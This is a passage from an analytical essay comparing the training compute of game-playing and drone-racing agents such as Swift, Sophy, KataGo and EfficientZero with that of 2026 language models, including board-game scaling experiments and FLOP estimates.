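The perception errors were partly random, so the team represented them with Gaussian processes, statistical models that can generate many plausible patterns of error. The acceleration errors were more predictable. For each simulated moment, the program found the five most similar moments in the recordings and applied their average correction.

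The team also compared Swift with other methods in simulation. Under ideal conditions, a controller that followed a precomputed path was fastest. With realistic air flow or perception errors, Swift could complete a lap, but that controller and two other learned policies could not. This comparison favoured Swift because it alone had data from real flights. When the team gave every method the same model of perception errors, all improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

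A second round of real flight and correction changed the simulated lap time by about 0.02 seconds. Fifty seconds of data were enough for this one track and drone, but the team had already fitted its basic aerodynamic model to other flights on the same track.

### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre indoor track. The humans had a week to practise, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

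| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds. It lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is weak evidence that it was the better racer, since a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 77% would fit the result. The time trials are stronger evidence of speed. Swift's median time for three laps was 16.98 seconds over 115 attempts, compared with 17.38 for the fastest human. It also took only 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, though its camera produced a quarter as many images per second as theirs.

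None of Swift's 31 inputs describes the opponent. Swift flies as fast as it can whether it is ahead or behind, while a human with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. The races therefore test precise control of a physical machine more than adaptation to an opponent. Swift can also fail when the lighting differs from that in training.

### Swift's compute and the idle GPU

Swift's policy has two hidden layers of 128 units, so its number of weights is

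31 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 4 = 20,864

A second network, which estimates future reward during training, is slightly larger because it also receives the drone's exact position, orientation and velocity. The two networks together have about 43,000 weights, and one forward pass through both takes 8.7 × 10^4 FLOP.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy for 10^8 simulated steps. Proximal policy optimization usually learns from each batch several times before discarding it, but they do not state how many passes Swift made. If the number is K, the operation count is

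Acting: 10^8 × 8.7 × 10^4 = 8.7 × 10^12 FLOP

Learning: K × 10^8 × 3 × 8.7 × 10^4 = K × 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP

The total is 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP with one pass and 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP with ten. Ten is a reasonable guess because the same laboratory used that number for a later racing drone. Continued training in the corrected simulator took another 2 × 10^7 steps, which raises the range to 4 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP.

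The hardware points to a far higher figure. The main training run took 50 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090, whose peak is about 3.56 × 10^13 FLOP/s:

3,000 seconds × 3.56 × 10^13 = 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP

This is the most computation the GPU could have done, and it is 400 to 3,000 times the operation count for the same run. Assuming the usual 33% utilisation, a hardware estimate would still be at least 130 times too high.

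The networks are too small to fully use an RTX 3090. The simulator ran 100 drones at once, and choosing one action for each took about 9 million operations, which the GPU could finish in a quarter of a microsecond at full speed. Training averaged 3 milliseconds per round of actions, so nearly all of that time must have gone to other work, such as calculating the drones' motion, moving data and starting thousands of small operations on the GPU.

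The simulator may have used more compute than the networks. The workstation's CPU has a peak of very roughly 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at 17% utilisation it would have performed about 8 × 10^14 operations in 50 minutes. Including these would still bring Swift's total to only about 10^15 FLOP.

Fast simulation also explains why Swift took much less time to train than Sophy. If each step represents a hundredth of a second, as in real flight, Swift practised for more than 11 days of simulated time in 50 minutes. Sophy trained in Gran Turismo, which could not run faster than real time.

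### What these totals leave out

The totals for Sophy and Swift cover the training of a final policy. Both agents also depended on other trained networks, measurements and human decisions:

- Training the gate detector probably took more compute than training Swift's policy. Based on its layer sizes, one forward pass takes on the order of 10^9 FLOP. The number of training images is unknown, but Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, trained a similar detector for 100 passes through what appear to be 4,000 images. The same amount of training would have taken about 10^15 FLOP for Swift's detector.
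- Both agents received a map of the track. Without one, Sophy would have had to recognise the road ahead from images, and Swift could not have used the gates to correct its position.
- People designed the rewards by hand. Sony AI balanced eight separate terms for Sophy over many experiments. In a 2025 project that Sony AI describes, language models wrote reward functions from short instructions, and the resulting agents were competitive with Sophy. This replaces some human work with computation by a much larger model.
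- People also selected the final policies. Sony AI saved thousands of versions of Sophy during its experiments, filtered them with automated tests and tournaments, and then relied on a committee and test drivers to choose among the best.

The largest omission for Sophy is probably the compute used by failed and exploratory experiments. Sony AI eventually had access to more than 1,000 PlayStations, enough to run about 48 racing experiments at once. If it had used them all continuously from January 2021, when its distributed training system began operating, until the October match, learning would have taken about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The real figure must be lower because access grew over time, but it could still be hundreds of times the compute of one final run.

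Swift also built on earlier work. A team from the University of Zurich came second in a 2019 drone-racing competition with a drone that reached 8 metres a second, about a third of Swift's top speed. The 50-minute run shows how little compute a team with this knowledge needs to train another policy for a known track.

### Racing from a camera in Gran Turismo

Sony AI and its collaborators later trained an agent without one of Sophy's main advantages, exact information about the track and opponents. The agent, described in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), drives from a 64 × 64 pixel image and sensors on the car. Its memory lets it keep track of cars that have moved out of view. During training, the critic still received the exact information, but the policy did not.

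The agent practised on 20 PlayStation 4s for 20,000 epochs, ten times the upper figure for Sophy, with batches of 512, half the size of Sophy's. If each epoch contained 6,000 updates, as Sophy's did, learning took roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times as much as a Sophy policy needed. Processing the small images accounts for little of the increase, since most of the network's weights are still in four layers of 2,048 units.

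Lee and colleagues tested the agent on three tracks, starting from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. It won by larger margins than a human champion on two tracks and in most comparisons on the third, where it spent more time in contact with other cars. On the narrow Tokyo track it also beat a version of Sophy, perhaps because Sophy represents other cars as points, without their orientation. The champion raced the same built-in drivers separately, so this doesn't show that the agent can beat top humans in the same race.

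Sophy became a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI reports that the version released in November 2023 could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and that later versions support over 500 cars. This is a much wider range of tasks than the three car and track pairs in 2021, though still within one game.

### Drones after Swift

Swift's successors moved in two directions. One group removed the need for motion-capture equipment, and another trained drones to race several opponents at once.

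MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won a contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 in which the organisers had designed both the track and the drones. It used one camera and an inertial sensor, and the rules banned external position measurements even during preparation. The team varied the simulated drone's properties widely, often by 40% or 50%, instead of correcting the simulator with exact flight data. The variation was meant to make the policy work on a real drone whose properties the team had never measured precisely.

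MonoRace's policy has three layers of 64 units, or about 10,000 weights, half as many as Swift's. It runs on a small flight-control chip and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies during the competition, with different balances between speed and safety. For the fastest one, the network that estimates future reward has three layers of 256 units, so each training example takes about three times as much compute as for Swift, despite the smaller policy.

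The MonoRace drone reached 100 km/h and eliminated three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, according to *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026). The race results are better evidence of the drone's speed than of its reliability. None of its three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, but MonoRace didn't record one in the final either. In the races they did finish, the human pilots took 19 to 24 seconds, while MonoRace's fastest time was 16.6 seconds.

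Another team at the same event used separate modules for planning a path and following it. Its drone reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the teams' perception systems also differed.

Swift's laboratory later added the opponents that Swift's training had lacked. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) gave each drone the relative positions and velocities of its competitors and trained it in a league inspired by AlphaStar's. Three quarters of its opponents were earlier versions of itself, and the rest came from a fixed group of 20 policies, some of which ignored other drones. The simulator also modelled the downward air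 flow from nearby propellers.

Training took 2 × 10^8 steps and about 27 hours on one RTX 4090. The policy and value networks have roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million weights each, and training made ten passes through each batch:

10 × 2 × 10^8 × 6 × (1.6 to 2.4 million weights) = 2 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP

This is again less than half a per cent of what the GPU could have done at peak speed. The total excludes the training of the fixed opponents, but it suggests that racing in traffic took about 100 times as much learning compute as Swift's solo flying.

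| Agent | Reported training hardware | Learning and acting (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sophy, one racing policy | One V100 or half an A100, 7–12 days; 21 PlayStation 4s | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^18 |
| Lee and colleagues' camera-based driver | 20 PlayStation 4s and a training server | About 3 × 10^19, if epochs match Sophy's |
| Swift | One RTX 3090, 50 minutes before fine-tuning | 4 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 |
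| Geles and colleagues' multi-drone racer | One RTX 4090, about 27 hours | 2 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^16 |

In simulated races against copies of themselves, with between one and eight drones on the track, the league-trained policies crashed in 23% of cases, compared with 78% for policies that ignored opponents. The league-trained drones also raced Marvin Schaepper, one of the three champions who had raced Swift. They completed all five one-against-one races and finished ahead of him in nearly every race, while he completed 53% of the course on average.

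These drones adapt to opponents in a way that Swift could not, but they relied more on external equipment. Forty-two motion-capture cameras tracked every drone, and a desktop computer ran the policies. In the one-against-one races, Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera, while the policy received the exact position and velocity of both aircraft.

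## Experiments on how playing strength depends on compute

Two kinds of experiment give a closer estimate of the compute a task requires than a laboratory's total does. In the first, researchers train many agents on one small game with different amounts of compute and measure how strength changes. In the board game Hex, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points until play becomes perfect. In the second, researchers use better methods to match a level of skill that earlier agents reached. In Go, an open program overtook an earlier one with about a fiftieth of the computation. However, agents that learn from much less play do not always use fewer operations.

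### Hex on boards of different sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons and training runs of different lengths. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the agents during training and rated them from 1,024 games between each pair. MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, was assigned a rating of zero. Training all the agents took about 500 GPU-hours.

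For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of compute. The rating stays near random play at first, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and levels off at perfect play. The rising part fits the formula

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Perfect play has a rating of 0, so on a 9 × 9 board it requires

log₁₀(training compute) = (430 × 9 + 4,400) / 510 = 16.2

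or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. An agent with a tenth of that compute would be 510 points weaker and score about 5% against a perfect opponent. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly 70% of games against the agent with half as much.

Increasing the board's side length by one multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A 9 × 9 board has nine times as many cells as a 3 × 3 board, but by this formula it needs about 115,000 times as much compute. This steep rise doesn't necessarily count against the general claim, because perfect play is a much higher standard than beating humans. If the formula held for a 19 × 19 board, perfect Hex would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go on a board of that size with less than a tenth of that compute.

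Curves fitted to the smaller boards also gave good forecasts for the larger ones, and the forecasts improved quickly as Jones added more board sizes. Jones found no sudden jump in strength at any particular amount of compute.

### Trading training for search

Jones's agents normally used 64 search steps per move. When Jones varied this between 1 and 512 on the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. For example, an agent that searches 150 steps per move would play about as well as one with ten times the training compute that searches 10. Jones suggests that search is an efficient substitute for training because it has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

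Whether a developer should put more compute into training or search depends on how much the agent will play. Training happens once, but search takes compute on every move. An agent that plays a few important matches can make up for limited training with long searches, while one that plays millions of games benefits more from extra training. A given amount of training compute therefore corresponds to a particular playing strength only when the amount of search is fixed.

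Search also has diminishing returns. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested one trained network with different amounts of search and measured its strength on a rating scale based on the chess engine Stockfish.

| Search steps per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 steps added 469 points, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. Part of the reason for the smaller gain may be that Braun's longest searches explored up to 16 lines at once, so some lines were chosen before earlier results were available.

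### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied how to divide compute between a larger network and more training in Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style agents with layers of 4 to 256 neurons, repeating each setting six times from different random starts. They counted only the compute for self-play, because their agents ran about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass.

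They gave each agent a strength γ, defined so that agent A's expected score against agent B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). With N for the number of weights and C for training compute, the results for Connect Four fit three power laws:

- Strength grows as N^0.88 when every network trains for long enough that compute is not the constraint.
- Strength grows as C^0.55 when the network has the best size for its compute.
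- The best network size grows as C^0.62.

The exponents for Pentago are almost identical: 0.87, 0.55 and 0.63.

Ten times the compute multiplies strength by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, which gives an expected score of 78% against an agent trained without the increase. This gain assumes that the developer makes the network about four times larger and uses the remaining factor of 2.4 for more practice. In Hex, the same tenfold increase gives an expected score of 95%. Neumann and Gros do not know why the results differ. The cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while Neumann and Gros varied only width. They also warn that different training settings could change their exponents, as happened with early scaling laws for language models.

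The most efficient agents in these experiments stopped training while still improving, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained for a long time with little improvement towards the end. Neumann and Gros suggest that, if their trend applies to Go, DeepMind could have got a stronger player from the same compute with a network up to 100 times larger. But they compare networks by number of weights, and AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network reuses its weights across the board. Comparing operations per forward pass instead could remove the entire gap.

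A larger network can play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), strength at checkers and Oware, a board game of capturing seeds, rose with network size and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger, so the agents had not reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions make up an unusually large share of the training data. The largest networks predicted results better in these late positions but worse in early ones, which matter more for winning. This could plausibly explain the drop in strength, but the evidence is mostly a correlation across four games.

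### KataGo and the cost of strong Go

The clearest measurement of falling compute requirements comes from Go. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which became stronger than ELF after 19 days on an average of about 27 V100s, using 1.4 GPU-years compared with ELF's 74. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of its games against ELF in three matches of 400 games each.

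Wu also compared the programs by estimated network operations during self-play to reduce the effect of differences in hardware and engineering. The ratio was again about 50, though Wu calls the measure crude. By the same measure, KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had trained for years.

At 33% utilisation, KataGo's hardware could have performed 2.3 × 10^20 operations at ordinary 32-bit speed, or 1.8 × 10^21 with the chips' low-precision units. The amount of search suggests that the higher figure is closer. KataGo recorded 241 million positions after searches of up to 1,000 steps, and played about three times as many moves after searches of up to 200. If every step had used the final network on a full board, the total would be 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Smaller early networks, smaller boards and reuse of the search tree reduce this total, so about 2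 × 10^21 FLOP is a reasonable estimate. That is less than a tenth of the compute used in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but the two programs never played each other.

Several changes helped KataGo train with less compute. It used a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, which let it finish more games and learn from more results. It also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, the final ownership of each point showed where the mistake was, which the result alone would not.

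Wu removed the techniques one at a time in two-day runs, and each removal made training take 1.25 to 1.65 times as long to reach the same rating. Together the techniques account for a factor of about nine, the product of roughly 3.6 from methods that could apply to other games and 2.6 from methods specific to Go. Wu suspects that the techniques help more in longer runs, and that differences in engineering explain some of the remaining gap.

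Developers used more compute even after training costs fell. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later, stronger KataGo networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100-days to train, about 30 times as much as the original run. *OLIVAW* (2021) reports that an agent for Othello, a smaller game than Go, reached the level of the best human players using commodity hardware and free cloud services.

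### Less play can mean more computation

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from two hours of play each. It builds on MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero that searches old positions again. Its median score over 26 games was 109% of the human tester's, while MuZero reached 23% with the same amount of play. The most important change was to give the learned model more feedback by training its predicted internal state to match the one it computes from the next real screen. Without this change, EfficientZero's median fell to 34%.

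Training took seven hours on four GPUs for each game. From the published layer sizes, one search of 50 steps takes about 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP, which gives the following operation count:

| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 100,000 decisions × 1.3 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Searching stored positions | 120,000 batches × 256 × 6 positions × 2 searches × 1.3 × 10^9 | 4.8 × 10^17 |
| Updating weights | 120,000 batches × 256 × about 2.7 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^16 |
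| Total | | 5.6 × 10^17 |

EfficientZero ran more than 3,000 searches on stored positions for every action it took in the game. Ye and colleagues identify this repeated search as the main computational bottleneck.

DeepMind's DQN had a similar score on these games after 500 times as much play. It used a small network and no search, and its layer sizes and update schedule imply about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so EfficientZero used roughly 20 times as much compute to reach that score. Using more compute to reduce the amount of play makes sense for a robot, which can practise only in real time, but EfficientZero's result is not evidence that the skill requires less compute.

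EfficientZero used 400 to 800 times fewer operations than a full MuZero run. MuZero's full runs scored far higher, though, so this ratio doesn't compare the compute needed to reach the same skill. Ye and colleagues report that MuZero used 64 TPUs, but DeepMind's own paper gives 40.

DreamerV3 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. The task requires gathering resources and making tools through thousands of low-level actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. That is about 58 days of play at Minecraft's 20 steps per second, whereas an experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

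The developers used DreamerV3's default settings, so the result did not depend on extensive tuning for Minecraft. It shows that each agent could find a diamond, but not that it could do so reliably. The number of game steps is also a poor measure of compute, because Dreamer agents train on imagined sequences from a learned model, which adds operations without adding game steps.

### Low-cost agents of 2025 and 2026

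Using a few GPUs, recent agents have reached top human level in games with hidden information. In Stratego, a board war game, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. DeepNash, the agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on an online platform. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

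Ataraxos learned to play in a week on 16 H100 GPUs. A second network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, took four more days to train on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the total cost was a few thousand dollars and that the main run cost about 1/500 as much as the earlier work. Ataraxos played 1/30 as many games and learned from 1/100 as many examples, so cheaper hardware or faster software alone cannot explain the saving.

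Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which two armies expand across a partly hidden grid. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. The agent led the public rankings for ten weeks and won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the community considers the best ever. It learned without the human games or league of opponents used for AlphaStar, and it received a reward only for the final result, unlike OpenAI Five. But the researchers placed the two bases only a few cells apart at the start of training, because an untrained agent almost never found a distant one.

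Both teams saved computation by training only on moves that turned out much better or worse than the network expected. In Generals.io, keeping a quarter of the moves halved the time per training round, but the agent learned no faster per game step. The agent needed fewer operations for the same amount of play, which is the reverse of EfficientZero's method. In Stratego, training only on selected moves made each round about 2.5 times as fast and also improved learning per game step.

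Braun's chess agent used the least expensive hardware of the three. It trained for 2.5 days on eight RTX 4070 SUPER gaming GPUs, which cost $43.20 to rent. Braun estimates that self-play involved 100 billion search steps. The early network needed about 4.5 × 10^8 FLOP per pass and the final one 8.3 × 10^8, so the run took roughly 6 × 10^19 to 8 × 10^19 operations, some of them on low-precision integers. The agent's rating of 3,251 comes from games against Stockfish and is not directly comparable with human ratings. It was about 400 points below the strongest setting on that scale, and further training raised it only slightly.

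| Agent | Hardware and time | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, original run | About 27 V100s, 19 days | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| EfficientZero, one Atari game | 4 GPUs, 7 hours | 6 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Ataraxos | 16 H100s for 7 days, 4 H100s for 4 days | 4 × 10^21 FLOP at 33% utilisation |
| Generals.io agent | 4 GPUs, 7 days | 8 × 10^20 FLOP, if H200s at 33% utilisation |
| Braun's chess agent | 8 RTX 4070 SUPERs, 2.5 days | 6 × 10^19 to 8 × 10^19 operations |

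The figures for Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent may be too high, because GPUs that also run a game rarely spend all their time on neural network arithmetic.

### Easier games and earlier projects

All these experiments used games that a computer can simulate exactly, and most used games it can also simulate very fast. Straka and colleagues' simulator can advance Generals.io by more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. The curves for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago therefore don't show how compute grows when practice is slow, rules are uncertain or success is hard to score.

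A developer can also use less compute by choosing an easier game. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learned CodeCraft, a simple strategy game, within hours on one GPU. Its author chose CodeCraft after estimating that it was about 10,000 times easier than Dota 2. The agents beat the best scripted opponents most of the time, but CodeCraft had no expert human players to compare them with.

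Like OpenAI's Rerun, the low-cost agents relied on knowledge from earlier and often more expensive projects. KataGo started from AlphaZero's published method, EfficientZero started from MuZero's, and Braun's chess agent drew on AlphaZero and KataGo. Braun's $43.20 does not cover the cost of development and evaluation, which included failed experiments. In one experiment, a rule based on training error replaced the current network with a network about 270 Elo points weaker.

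## Comparison with the compute of language models

A language model trained with 10^26 FLOP used a few hundred to a few thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five or MuZero's Go agent. It used roughly 20 million times as much as one Gran Turismo Sophy policy and at least 100 billion times as much as Swift. These differences are far larger than the uncertainty in the agents' totals, so the narrow claim is true for language models of 2026, although it would have been false for those of 2020.

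| Agent | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Method | 10^26 FLOP divided by the agent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 | Operation count | 250 to 670 |
| MuZero, Go | 2019 | 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 | Hardware estimate with an inferred run length, and operation count | 500 to 3,300 |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 2019 | 2.4 × 10^20 to 4.5 × 10^20 | Hardware estimate and operation count | 220,000 to 420,000 |
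| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^23 | Hardware estimate | 420 to 830 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 9 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 | Reported learning compute, plus estimates of acting and simulator compute | 830 to 1,100 |
| Sophy, one racing policy | 2022 | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^18 | Hardware estimate and operation count | 17 million to 33 million |
| Swift | 2023 | 4 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | Operation count | 330 billion to 2.5 trillion |

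The last two rows leave out most simulator compute. Including the compute that Sophy's PlayStations used to render unused graphics would lower Sophy's ratio to between 5 and 10 million. Including simulator compute for Swift would lower Swift's ratio to about 100 billion.

### Why 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable yardstick

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier training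 on text.

Some models used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using that figure would make every ratio in the table five times larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Before the disclosure, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* had put Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

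Anthropic described many of its 2026 models as needing "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, so the ratios for those models are smaller than those in the table. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used only about 60 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

### AlphaGo Zero was large until language models grew

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master used far more compute than the other models of 2017. Including them makes later growth in compute look slower, so Sevilla and colleagues left both out of one of their charts of record-setting models.

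Language models reached that level in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion word fragments, so the rule of thumb for language models gives

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is the same as the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Google's chatbot Meena, also from 2020, took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP by alexlyzhov's hardware estimate. OpenAI's earlier GPT and GPT-2 both took less than 10^23 FLOP.

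After that, training compute kept growing for language models but not for game-playing agents. Rahman and colleagues list no game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP after 2017, although AlphaStar's estimated total exceeds that threshold. Epoch AI found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, none of them a game-playing system. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 65 times AlphaGo Zero's total, and that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26, about 1,400 times AlphaGo Zero's total.

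Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The growth has not been steady. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of training on text, but OpenAI used less.

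Hardware has also changed what counts as a modest amount of training compute. According to Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP an hour. If self-play ran as efficiently as language-model training, the data centre could repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run in just over half an hour.

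Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10^23 FLOP would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at cloud prices from the end of 2023. At those prices, AlphaGo Zero's run would have cost around a million dollars, which few university groups could pay for one experiment. Anthropic, by contrast, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although much of that goes on serving customers and on experiments. The final runs of Sophy and Swift and MuZero's training on a single Atari game were cheap by comparison.

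### One task against many

One training run gives a language model many abilities but gives each agent only one. A language model run of 10^26 FLOP uses enough compute to train about 310 AlphaGo Zeros, 950 OpenAI Fives, or at least 220,000 MuZero agents for single Atari games. A developer who wanted programs for 1,000 tasks as demanding as Go would therefore use less compute by training one such language model than by training an agent for each task, provided that the model learned all the tasks as well as the agents would.

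Language models have not generally matched specialist programs at the games those programs were built for. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model, released in May 2026, scored 52% on a set of chess puzzles, and that the best model Epoch AI tracks scored 79%. Braun's chess agent used less than 10^20 FLOP to reach a rating of 3,251, a level of play far above any human's. Puzzle scores and ratings measure different things, so the size of the gap is unclear.

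Compute per task thus favours the language model when there are many tasks and the specialist when one task must be done extremely well. The calculation omits one advantage of the language model, its ability to at least attempt a 311th task, which none of 310 separate agents could do.

### Learning from text and learning from a simulator

Training compute totals leave out help that both kinds of system get. A language model learns from text in which people have recorded the results of their own trial and error. A game-playing agent has a simulator that supplies unlimited practice and an exact score. We can't convert this help into FLOP, but we can compare how many examples each system learned from and how much compute it used per example.

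Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, learned from about 1.1 × 10^13 decisions by individual heroes, and Meta's Llama 3.1 learned from 1.5 × 10^13 word fragments. These counts are close, but training Llama took almost 3,000 times as much compute as updating Rerun's weights. Nearly all of the difference comes from network size, since Llama has 405 billion weights and Rerun has 159 million.

Rerun probably learned less from each Dota 2 decision than Llama learned from each word fragment, because two decisions an eighth of a second apart are almost the same. Even so, the comparison suggests that the language model's compute is used mainly for breadth, since Llama's network has to store facts and skills from thousands of subjects and Rerun's has to store only what matters in a game with 17 heroes.

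This suggests that pursuing a goal takes little compute and that knowledge accounts for the rest, which supports the general claim only if an agent can do without that knowledge. Someone running a company has to understand contracts, customers and software, and an agent without this knowledge would have to get it by trial and error, which would also take compute. The disagreement is therefore about how much an agent must know before it can act well in unfamiliar situations. The six agents provide little evidence on that because their tasks required little general knowledge.

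### Better methods since 2017

Language models of 2026 also benefit from better training methods than the older agents had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Over the six years from GPT-3 to 2026, that compounds to a factor of about 47,000. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 has abilities that would have required almost 5 × 10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2020.

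That extrapolation is fragile because the rate depends heavily on which models are included. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates a rate ten times higher. A commenter objects that most of this result comes from Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with far less compute.

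The sixfold rate should not be applied to small agents because, as Tom Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one change to a network's design saves about 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

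Go offers a way to check the sixfold annual rate. Nine years of such gains would multiply efficiency by 10 million, so training a program as strong as AlphaGo Zero would take only about 3 × 10^16 FLOP in 2026. Jones's formula gives roughly the same amount for perfect play at Hex on a 9 × 9 board. By comparison, KataGo took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train.

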